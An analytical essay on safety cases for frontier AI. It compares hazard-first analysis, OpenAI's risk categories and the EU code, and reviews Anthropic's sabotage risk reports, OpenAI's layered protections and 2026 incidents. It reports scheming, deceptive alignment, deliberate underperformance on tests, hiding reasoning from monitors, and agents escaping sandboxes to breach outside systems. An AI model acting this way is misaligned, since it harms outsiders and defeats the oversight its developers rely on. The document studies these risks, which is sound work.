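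When Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times, the panel's answers varied little, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. Good calibration on general news questions is also weak evidence about whether a particular company's tests are sound.

Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The numbers can still help developers compare possible improvements. In the example above, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would increase the overall figure by half, while raising confidence in the five-day update from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. The developer would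 therefore know to work on detection first, even without trusting the overall figure.

### Starting with the hazards

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI researchers have adopted the safety case. All three work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, and Habli also co-wrote the BIG Argument paper. They say that people writing safety cases for frontier AI typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in other industries start by defining the system and its setting and identifying its hazards, and they keep the safety case up to date from early design until the system is retired.

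They use aircraft as a comparison. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. If those researchers leave out the methods those industries used, that record no longer supports their argument.

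An inability argument can partly justify leaving out how the developer built the model, because that history does not matter if the model truly cannot help an attacker. But the history still affects how far a test result can be trusted, since a low score on a subject is easier to believe if the developer can show that it removed material on that subject from the training data. Once a model is capable of causing harm, the omission is no longer justified, and decisions made early in development become part of the safety case.

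The template is also less one-sided than the objection suggests, because Goemans and colleagues propose a hazard analysis to check the list of risk types and ask developers for a risk analysis to find risk models. But they carry out neither. Their worked example starts with one risk model they have already chosen, so readers can see how to test it but not how to find the others.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template's claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They object that the template supports this claim directly with evidence about monitoring, revision and emergency procedures, without an argument connecting the two. They are right that an argument is missing, because Goemans and colleagues explain why each kind of evidence is useful, but not how three procedures for responding to an attack could together mean there is no risk.

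The expanded version by Barrett and colleagues in 2025 shows what such an argument might look like. The developer claims that it would take the system offline within seven days, and that an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no past novel attack did more than that in the seven days after its detection. This argument has two problems. It would show only that the harm is limited, which is weaker than "no risk". The two seven-day periods also start at different times, because the developer's includes up to a day before detection. Barrett and colleagues say that the details are hypothetical and do not claim that the argument is strong, but a reviewer could find these problems only once the argument was written down.

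### Two hazardous events

Feakins and colleagues also offer an argument of their own, in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this between two hazardous events, which they define as events that can cause harm:

- **Weapons capability:** the system can help someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
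- **Deceptive alignment:** the system appears to share its developers' aims but in fact has others.

For each event, they argue that the developer controls the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards. With weapons capability, for example, the developer would first recognise that it cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data. It would then train the system to refuse harmful requests, add further protection because this training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk and who accepts it.

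This structure has an advantage over the template because the developer has to say what it did about a danger at each stage, and a reviewer would easily see a blank under "development". The list of stages is also much easier to complete than a list of hazards. But measures at several stages can share a weakness, as the train door's safeguards did when both relied on the same sensors, so the developer would need to show that the measures do not all fail together.

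The list of hazardous events, like the template's list of risk models, is incomplete. Feakins and colleagues describe their two events as examples from many, and say it is still unclear which events a safety case for frontier AI should include. Addressing both events would therefore not establish the top goal. Their evidence comes from published research by different groups, so it illustrates what a developer might cite but does not show that any particular system is safe.

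The evidence about the first event also depends on the argument about the second. Suppose a developer cites poor test results to show that a system lacks knowledge of weapons. If the system is deceptively aligned, it may have underperformed on purpose, and the results prove little. Goemans and colleagues address this dependence with their claim about deliberate underperformance, although they considered it very unlikely that 2024 models were capable of it.

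An STPA analyst would probably not call either of these a hazard. Deceptive alignment is closer to a cause, because it is a reason a system might do something dangerous. A hazard would be a state such as "the system gives a user working instructions for a weapon". A system with no hidden aims could also do this by mistake, and a search for the causes of deceptive alignment would not find that mistake. The York authors use the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

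### A robot maker borrows an inability argument

The same gap appears when a company builds a product on someone else's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, so its safety team has to address the new dangers that the agent might make mistakes or scheme (secretly pursue its own aims).

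In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which concluded that scheming by the model could not cause severe harm when Google used it internally. The fictional safety team hoped to use this real argument as a ready-made component of its own safety case, as a lift manufacturer might rely on the brake supplier's documents.

The component did not fit because it covered Google's own offices, where Google could make assumptions about how well its staff oversaw the model, and because it concerned much larger harms. The team took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. An accident that cost $200 million would be consistent with Google's claim but 20 times RobotCorp's limit. The team also found serious defeaters in the original argument and could not resolve them.

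It therefore changed three things:

| | At first | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The coding agent, for general use in the company | The agent for product developers only, along with how RobotCorp develops software, how it learns from problems and where its robots work |
| The argument | The model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming | RobotCorp has ways to detect, prevent or recover from harm along each identified risk pathway |
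| The decision | Deploy the agent | Invest in further safeguards and evidence, and decide on deployment later |

A risk pathway is a chain of events that leads from a cause to a harm. For example, the agent might write faulty code for a robot arm, a reviewer might approve it, and the arm might then move too fast beside a worker. RobotCorp could act at each link in this chain, such as by improving its testing or fitting a speed limiter that works independently of the agent's code.

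### What the repair adds

The speed limiter shows the main benefit because, like the Therac-20's interlocks, it works whatever caused the fault, whether the agent was scheming, made an honest mistake or misunderstood an instruction. An inability argument about scheming does not cover mistakes, and a more capable model could suddenly make it false.

The repair also replaces the developer's list of losses with RobotCorp's. A supplier of general-purpose models cannot know that a particular robot works within reach of a particular person. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give their customers component safety cases, and say that developers do not currently do this. A customer could learn from these which settings and harms the developer had considered, but would still need its own list of pathways.

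Widening the system can reveal harms that the first version omitted. One challenge Barrett and colleagues record is code already in shipped products. If RobotCorp switched the agent off after finding a problem, robots in its customers' factories would still be running code the agent had written. The company would have to find and update those robots, and an argument about the agent alone would not have covered this.

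However, the list of pathways depends on the people who wrote it. The team looked for defeaters in a brainstorming session and later compared its case with work from other fields, including guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on employees who misuse their access. That guidance alone was enough to show that the coverage claim was false, because the case had not considered that the AI might have a harmful influence on staff or might help someone else to reach the company's systems or data. The team thought both possibilities deserved further investigation but ran out of time.

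The safeguards also rest on judgement. Barrett and colleagues had little evidence that the new controls were adequate, and they did not assess the remaining risk or their confidence in the case. This was partly unavoidable because RobotCorp is fictional and has no test results or accident records. Without such records, nobody can check the pathways against real incidents, as researchers did with the two aircraft that lost both engines.

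The third change makes the argument easier to support because the team replaced its claim with a weaker one, "It is worth paying for more safeguards and tests." That claim can be true of an agent that would be dangerous to deploy, so the repair has not yet produced a safety case for deployment. The change was still sensible in the circumstances, and more honest than forcing the evidence to fit the original claim.

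A small team spent 12 weeks on the exercise, mainly to try out a method for showing that decision-makers understand what they are approving. Bloomfield, who developed the method, and the other co-authors credit it with driving the changes to the system and the decision. No second team worked on the same problem with a standard hazard analysis, so the improvements may have come from the method or simply from asking what could hurt the people who work beside RobotCorp's robots.

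## Who decides which losses are named: OpenAI's categories and the EU code

RobotCorp could name its own losses because it knew what its robots did and who worked beside them. The developer of a general-purpose model has to name losses on behalf of millions of people who will use the model in ways the developer cannot foresee, and many of them may disagree with the losses it chooses.

Choosing the losses is unlike the other steps of a safety case. An engineer can inspect a lift to find out whether a worn switch can let it move with its doors open, but people have to decide how bad a ten-minute wait for the lift is and whose job it is to prevent it. If a tenant misses a job interview because the lift was slow, the owner may agree that this is a serious loss and still not accept responsibility for it.

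Hazard analysis cannot settle either matter, because it starts from a list of losses. Mylius's six losses were all losses to the company, and no later step of STPA would have corrected that. An accident can reveal a missing cause, but a missing loss usually comes to light when someone objects to an outcome the analysts were willing to accept. If a company's own staff write the list, outsiders may not be able to object until after deployment.

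### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", the kind it watches most closely, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

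| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Example of what this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | A danger that nobody can yet explain step by step |
| Measurable | Tests of the model can closely track the potential for the harm | A gradual loss of trust in the news, which no test before release could predict |
| Severe | A plausible threat model reaches the level of severe harm | A fault that kills 300 people |
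| Net new | Without frontier AI, the same people could not do the same harm on the same scale or at the same cost | Fraud that criminals could already commit as cheaply in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it | A slow rise in unemployment that governments could still reverse |

These criteria are sensible for deciding what to test, but they would be a poor way to choose losses. An STPA analyst names a loss before looking for its causes, so the list can include a loss that nobody has found a path to. Whether a risk can be measured depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A risk is not smaller because nobody can measure it, and it may be harder to control.

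OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. These are routes by which a model could contribute to a loss in the STPA sense, not losses themselves. The losses are in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. OpenAI has therefore made two separate choices, which losses to count and which routes to them to track.

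A second group, the "Research Categories", contains five capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria:

- working for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving and copying itself without help
- undermining safeguards
- helping someone to make nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A model that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. The Research Categories have no such thresholds, but OpenAI promises to study the threats, improve ways of measuring them and publish summaries where feasible. Some findings in these categories would still add requirements. For example, if a model with High cyber capabilities could also undermine safeguards, OpenAI would have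 to show that the safeguards worked despite this ability.

In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities from its tracked list to its research list, although most people would name a nuclear explosion in a city as an unacceptable loss. It said that it could not fully study these capabilities without classified information, and that physical barriers, such as the need to obtain fissile material, make a weapon hard to build. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons.

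OpenAI's account therefore implies that its three Tracked Categories do not cover every route to severe harm. A developer that controlled the risks in all three could not conclude that its model would cause no severe harm.

Other companies' lists provide only a limited check on OpenAI's. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, so if both companies leave out the same risk, they may not have done so independently.

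### How persuasion left the list

The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning the use of models to change what people believe, as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, a history Andrew Maynard traces in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026).

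The reasons OpenAI gave were that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society and that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

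One of these reasons is about responsibility and the other is about which harms count. Neither is a finding about how persuasive models are, so a better persuasion test might not have changed the decision.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points to the Critical threshold in the framework's first version, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. A model that persuasive could plausibly lead to deaths, such as by talking people into violence. Mowshowitz also objects that persuasion did not even become a Research Category, and says similar frameworks at other companies lacked it too.

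The definition also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose a campaign of AI-written falsehoods changes the result of a national election, but nobody is hurt and the economy is unaffected. Under OpenAI's definition, this is not a severe harm. Someone who values fair elections would call the outcome unacceptable, even if they accepted all of OpenAI's facts about the model.

### The version in force in late 2026

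In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra and could not rule out that the model met it. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

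The rewrite had apparently not replaced the 2025 version by mid-November. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement as its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three Tracked Categories. No post listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November announces a new framework.

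The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, security and alignment during training. They could help the company control the risks already on its list, but they do not add any new losses to it or restore persuasion.

### A fixed list and an open-ended search

Regulators had already brought part of it back. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to meet their legally binding obligations under the AI Act. Maynard notes that OpenAI and most of its major rivals signed it.

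The code names four "systemic" risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each signatory must also look for others by listing the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, considering the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic.

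The EU code's fixed list guards against a company dropping a risk that is awkward or expensive to manage. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its own framework, but not manipulation from the code. Reviewers can also quickly check whether a company has assessed all four risks, and compare its work with other companies'. The list does not protect against a danger its drafters did not think of.

An open-ended search can find such a danger, but its results depend on who searches and how hard they try. A company that doesn't want to add a fifth risk can search briefly and report that there isn't one. Reviewers therefore need to see what the company considered and why it rejected each candidate, much as Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to record the losses they leave out. OpenAI published its reasons for removing persuasion, so Mowshowitz could dispute them.

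OpenAI describes both parts of its process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It says it draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. It currently addresses only the four systemic risks that the code requires. The search may have found no others that qualified, or it may have been too narrow. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the published document is a summary and does not list the candidates that OpenAI rejected.

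Listing a risk also does not ensure that anyone can control it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no levels for it, although it has levels for the other three risks. It thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing before release. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on what users do with the model, but monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun. A safety case could not yet claim much about manipulation on this basis.

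### California's definition

The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's systemic risks include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also counts serious injuries, but it applies only if the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

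OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. They differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal requirements, including those of California and the EU |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
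| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, without levels |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category | Included, but the higher levels describe only biological and chemical threats |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |

A cyberattack that killed nobody but did $20 billion of damage would be far above California's legal threshold and far below OpenAI's. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model posed no significant risk of "severe harm" while expecting damage that California law defines as catastrophic. Readers of such a claim need to know which definition it uses.

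The words "single incident" probably also exclude deaths that occur separately. If a model gave fatal medical advice to 1,000 people in different towns over a year, the total would be 20 times the threshold of 50, but each death would probably count as a separate incident. A limit on the size of an incident works well for explosions and epidemics but badly for harm spread thinly across many users.

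### Short lists and orphan risks

The main argument for a short list is that it concentrates effort. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention proportionate to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. If evaluators divide 900 hours of testing evenly, each category gets 300 hours when there are three categories but 30 hours when there are 30.

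A short list is also easier to enforce. OpenAI's framework attaches serious consequences to its thresholds, including a halt to development in some circumstances, so a false alarm is disruptive. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a harmless model has crossed a threshold. If the tests are independent, three of them would give at least one false alarm for 14% of harmless models, and 30 would for 79%. A company with so many false alarms would probably weaken the tests or learn to ignore them. The Nimrod's safety case had a related problem, in that its list was long and too little work went into each entry.

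Maynard's argument concerns the risks that a short list leaves out. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, some for their own purposes and some to comply with the law. He calls a risk an "orphan" if it matters but does not get the attention it deserves. In his account, four filters determine which risks survive in the frameworks that companies write for themselves:

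- **Measurability:** whether anyone can measure the risk
- **Severity:** whether the harm is large enough
- **Auditability:** whether someone can check how the company manages the risk
- **Competitive cost:** what managing the risk costs a company relative to its rivals

Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. He found that companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires it, but omit it from most of the frameworks they choose for themselves. Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents in May 2026. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown since April 2025, but who influenced the list of risks had changed.

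OpenAI's two frameworks support this account of who chooses the risks. OpenAI's published criteria include two of Maynard's filters, measurability and severity. The evidence for competitive cost is less direct, because no company lists it as a reason to drop a risk. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. This shows that competition can affect how OpenAI controls a risk, but not that it affects which risks OpenAI names. Researchers could test for that by comparing risks of similar severity and measurability to see whether companies more often drop the ones that cost more to manage.

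OpenAI still investigates influence operations and restricts political uses, so it could argue that it never left persuasion unaddressed. Maynard accepts that these measures are real but objects that they are discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of how the commitments change. If the team that investigates influence operations lost half its staff, OpenAI would not have to revise its Preparedness Framework, and outsiders might never find out.

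Maynard proposes treating risk as a threat to something people value, which would reveal more losses. But people value too many things for a company to test a model against all of them. Regulators' lists also leave out some losses, and widespread job losses appear in neither of OpenAI's frameworks.

A company could use a different list for each purpose. It could publish a long list of losses, compiled with people outside the company, and set thresholds for the few risks it can measure well. For every other loss, it would say who is responsible and what they are doing about it. OpenAI's Research Categories partly do this, but they do not include persuasion.

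### Safe with respect to which losses

A safety case based on a short list of losses can still be sound if its top claim is limited to those losses. The claim "safe to deploy" requires the premise that every unacceptable outcome is on the list. An author who cannot support that premise should claim only "safe with respect to these losses". A reviewer can accept this weaker claim without agreeing that no other loss matters.

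Authors can narrow a claim by loss, by route or by both:

| What the author examined | Strongest claim that the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| Every loss that stakeholders would find unacceptable | The model is safe to deploy in this setting |
| Mass death or injury, by any route | The model is safe with respect to mass death or injury in this setting |
| Mass death or injury, through biological weapons and cyberattacks only | The model is safe with respect to mass death or injury from biological weapons and cyberattacks in this setting |

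Narrowing by loss removes only the coverage claim about losses, but the author must still show that no other route leads to mass death or injury. Narrowing by route removes that requirement too, so the last claim in the table is much easier to support than the one above it. A safety case that addressed only OpenAI's Tracked Categories would be limited in both ways, so "the model will not cause severe harm" would overstate what it had shown.

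The qualifier is easy to lose. An engineer may write "safe with respect to mass death or injury from biological weapons and cyberattacks", a manager may shorten it to "safe with respect to catastrophic risk", and the board may hear "safe". The limits should therefore be part of the claim itself, with a list beside it of the losses it does not cover. For the lift, the owner might write: "The lift is safe with respect to injury. We have not considered whether wheelchair users can reach the buttons, and the building manager will decide that before it opens."

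The decision to deploy cannot be limited in the same way, because a deployed model can cause any kind of loss, including kinds that nobody examined. A board or regulator that receives a limited claim has to get evidence about the other losses elsewhere, or openly accept that it has none.

It also has to check for safeguards that reduce a listed loss by causing an unlisted one. Suppose a company stores and reads its users' conversations to catch anyone planning an attack. If the list includes mass death but not loss of privacy, more surveillance can only strengthen the safety case, however much users object.

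## Anthropic's and OpenAI's published arguments, tested by the incidents of 2026

Anthropic published a limited claim of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers only sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report puts the risk from Anthropic's deployed models at "very low, but not completely negligible".

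The report was practice for an obligation that did not yet apply. Anthropic's policy committed it to making an "affirmative case" about misalignment once its models passed a certain level of capability. The case would have to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. That wording requires a list of risks but not a claim that the list is complete. Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a limit set in advance.

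### Nine pathways and three general claims

The pilot report lists nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could set up a later catastrophe. They involve bad work on safety research, tampering with code or training data, leaks, models running outside their developer's control, and interference with governments or other AI companies. For each pathway, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong they are.

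Anthropic also makes three claims about Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began, that apply to every pathway:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

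These claims partly make up for gaps in the list. A model that cannot carry out a long, secret plan cannot carry out one that nobody has listed, just as a relay that cuts a lift's motor protects against software errors nobody has thought of. But the claims do not cover short, simple sabotage.

The three claims make the nine pathways depend on one another. Suppose each pathway has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe if all three claims are true, and a 1 in 100 chance if any of them is false. If the claims are certain, the total risk is at most 0.09%. A 5% chance that any of them is false raises that limit to about 0.54%, six times as much, without adding a pathway.

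Bowman and colleagues do not consider the general claims sufficient, so they also analyse nine pathways they call the most salient, either because they are likely or because researchers have written a lot about them. In sketches from 2024, Anthropic had grouped sabotage into three threats: harming an organisation's work, hiding behaviour until deployment and undermining oversight. Most of the nine are more specific versions of these threats. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially, which suggests that the list was not yet stable.

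### What METR accepted and disputed

The main outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. The review also accepted the inference from low risk on all nine pathways to low sabotage risk overall, which is the step that matters most for coverage, but did not explain why METR thought the list of pathways was long enough.

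METR did find what it considered a minor gap in two of the pathways. Anthropic had considered whether a model could spoil safety research while carrying it out, but paid too little attention to whether a model could steer researchers towards the wrong questions. The gap was a missing cause under a listed item, like the programming errors missing from the Therac-25's fault tree.

METR's main disagreement was with the general claims. Anthropic relied partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on misaligned aims, or recognise that it was being tested, without mentioning it in that reasoning. That would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's tests on every pathway. But METR thought this unlikely, and doubted that a model with such limited abilities could do much harm.

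One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its evidence. Training can put pressure on a model's written reasoning, for example by penalising certain statements, and this may teach the model to leave things out. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

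METR saw unredacted drafts and private evidence, but it managed to interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models. The review ran from 20 August to 28 October, when customers were already using the models, so it came too late to affect the decision to release them, though it could still improve the argument.

### The reports of February 2026

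Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways and reaches a similar conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

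A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare disasters, as are a robotaxi's miles without an accident. The evidence is even weaker for sabotage, because Anthropic defines sabotage by its contribution to a later catastrophe. The incident record also depends on what companies notice and disclose. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025.

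METR was more critical of another Anthropic document from February, a wider risk report. One section argues that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's reviewers say in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they do not think the report adequately supports this conclusion. A reviewer of a safety case should reject an inadequate argument even if its conclusion may be true, but METR had no power to do so.

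### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI's proposal concerns an earlier stage, when a model is still in training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model may use tools and run code while attempting them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

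The proposal has three technical layers. Alignment training should make the model less likely to attempt something harmful, containment should limit what it can reach, and monitoring should detect an attempt in time for someone to stop it. As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

Under the proposal, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The proposal also includes a pre-mortem, a search for defeaters before the run begins in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why.

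The guidelines include an item called "residual risk completeness", where residual risk is the risk left after the safeguards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says of this item that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He does not elaborate, but a list of everything the safeguards might miss needs a coverage claim, just as a list of hazards does.

OpenAI had made part of the proposal compulsory by November. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent, whether for training or evaluation, must be linked to an approved safety case. The company can stop such a job within 35 seconds of an order.

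OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the layered argument to deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before use by the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can reach. Later, when the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient.

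### Omitted paths and shared causes

A pathway list and a set of layers can each support the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely, but they need different assumptions:

| | Pathway list | Layers of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk on each listed pathway is very low | Each layer stops most of what gets past the others |
| Additional assumption | No important pathway is missing | The layers rarely fail together |
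| How it fails | Harm arrives by an unlisted pathway | One cause defeats several layers |
| Question for a reviewer | How did the company search for pathways? | What do the layers have in common? |

Like RobotCorp's speed limiter, layers can work against causes nobody has listed. But a shared cause of failure can make the combined protection much weaker than it looks. Suppose three layers each miss 1 in 20 harmful attempts independently, so that 1 in 8,000 gets past all three. If a shared cause also defeats all three in 1 in 200 attempts, about 1 in 195 gets through, roughly 40 times as many. Halving each layer's independent miss rate would then reduce the overall rate by only about 2%.

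A model's written reasoning is one possible shared cause. Developers read it to judge whether a model is aligned and to monitor what it does, so both layers become less reliable if the reasoning becomes harder to follow. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed raised the same problem in a letter to its board. Sandboxes do not depend on readable reasoning, so they are worth keeping even if monitoring improves.

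AI models could also become a shared cause of failure if they provide several of the layers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If one model checks the sandbox and a closely related model monitors what happens inside it, both may miss the same problem.

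Outside assessors could look for such links. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them.
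4. People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could subvert its developer without detectable reasoning, a clean result in tests or in everyday use would be weaker evidence. Apollo should therefore not count the four claims as independent reasons for confidence, and serious doubt about the fourth should lower its confidence in the second and third.

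### What the incidents show about the lists

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures "not captured" by the company's existing evaluations. OpenAI had seen them when a few employees used a model built for long tasks. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model and its safeguards. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

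After that, a good score on the old tests could no longer support a claim about how the model would behave in use. OpenAI relied instead on limiting and monitoring the model's use, and on being able to stop it. This approach requires less foresight, but it works only if the safeguards hold while people learn what the model does.

Three other incidents also test the companies' published arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access that its environment should have prevented.

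| Incident | Had the company named the harm? | Had it named the hazard? | Had it named the cause? | Where the argument fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | In kind, but its framework counts only much larger damage | Partly, as a research topic without thresholds | Not this combination of weaknesses | Protection during testing |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | No, unless it contributed to a later catastrophe | Not among the pilot report's nine pathways | No | The list of pathways |
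| OpenAI's September training run | Yes, after July | Yes | Not the specific error | The response to the alert |

OpenAI had listed cyberattacks among its most serious concerns well before July. Its 2025 framework also named undermining safeguards, but only as a Research Category. The framework required safeguards for models at the High level before deployment, but the breach happened before the model was deployed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) attributes the breach to a combination of several weaknesses. No list could have included every such combination, so the more serious failure was relying too heavily on containment. OpenAI has since said that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

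The Anthropic incidents show a different gap. All nine pathways in the pilot report concern sabotage by a misaligned model, but a model can also harm outsiders while trying to complete its assigned task if the evaluation has the wrong settings. The cause may then be the test rather than the model's aims. An STPA analyst who drew the people setting up the evaluation as controllers would have asked when starting it would be unsafe. The incidents do not refute Anthropic's conclusion, which concerned catastrophes and earlier models, but they show that a model correctly described as having "very low sabotage risk" can still break into other people's systems.

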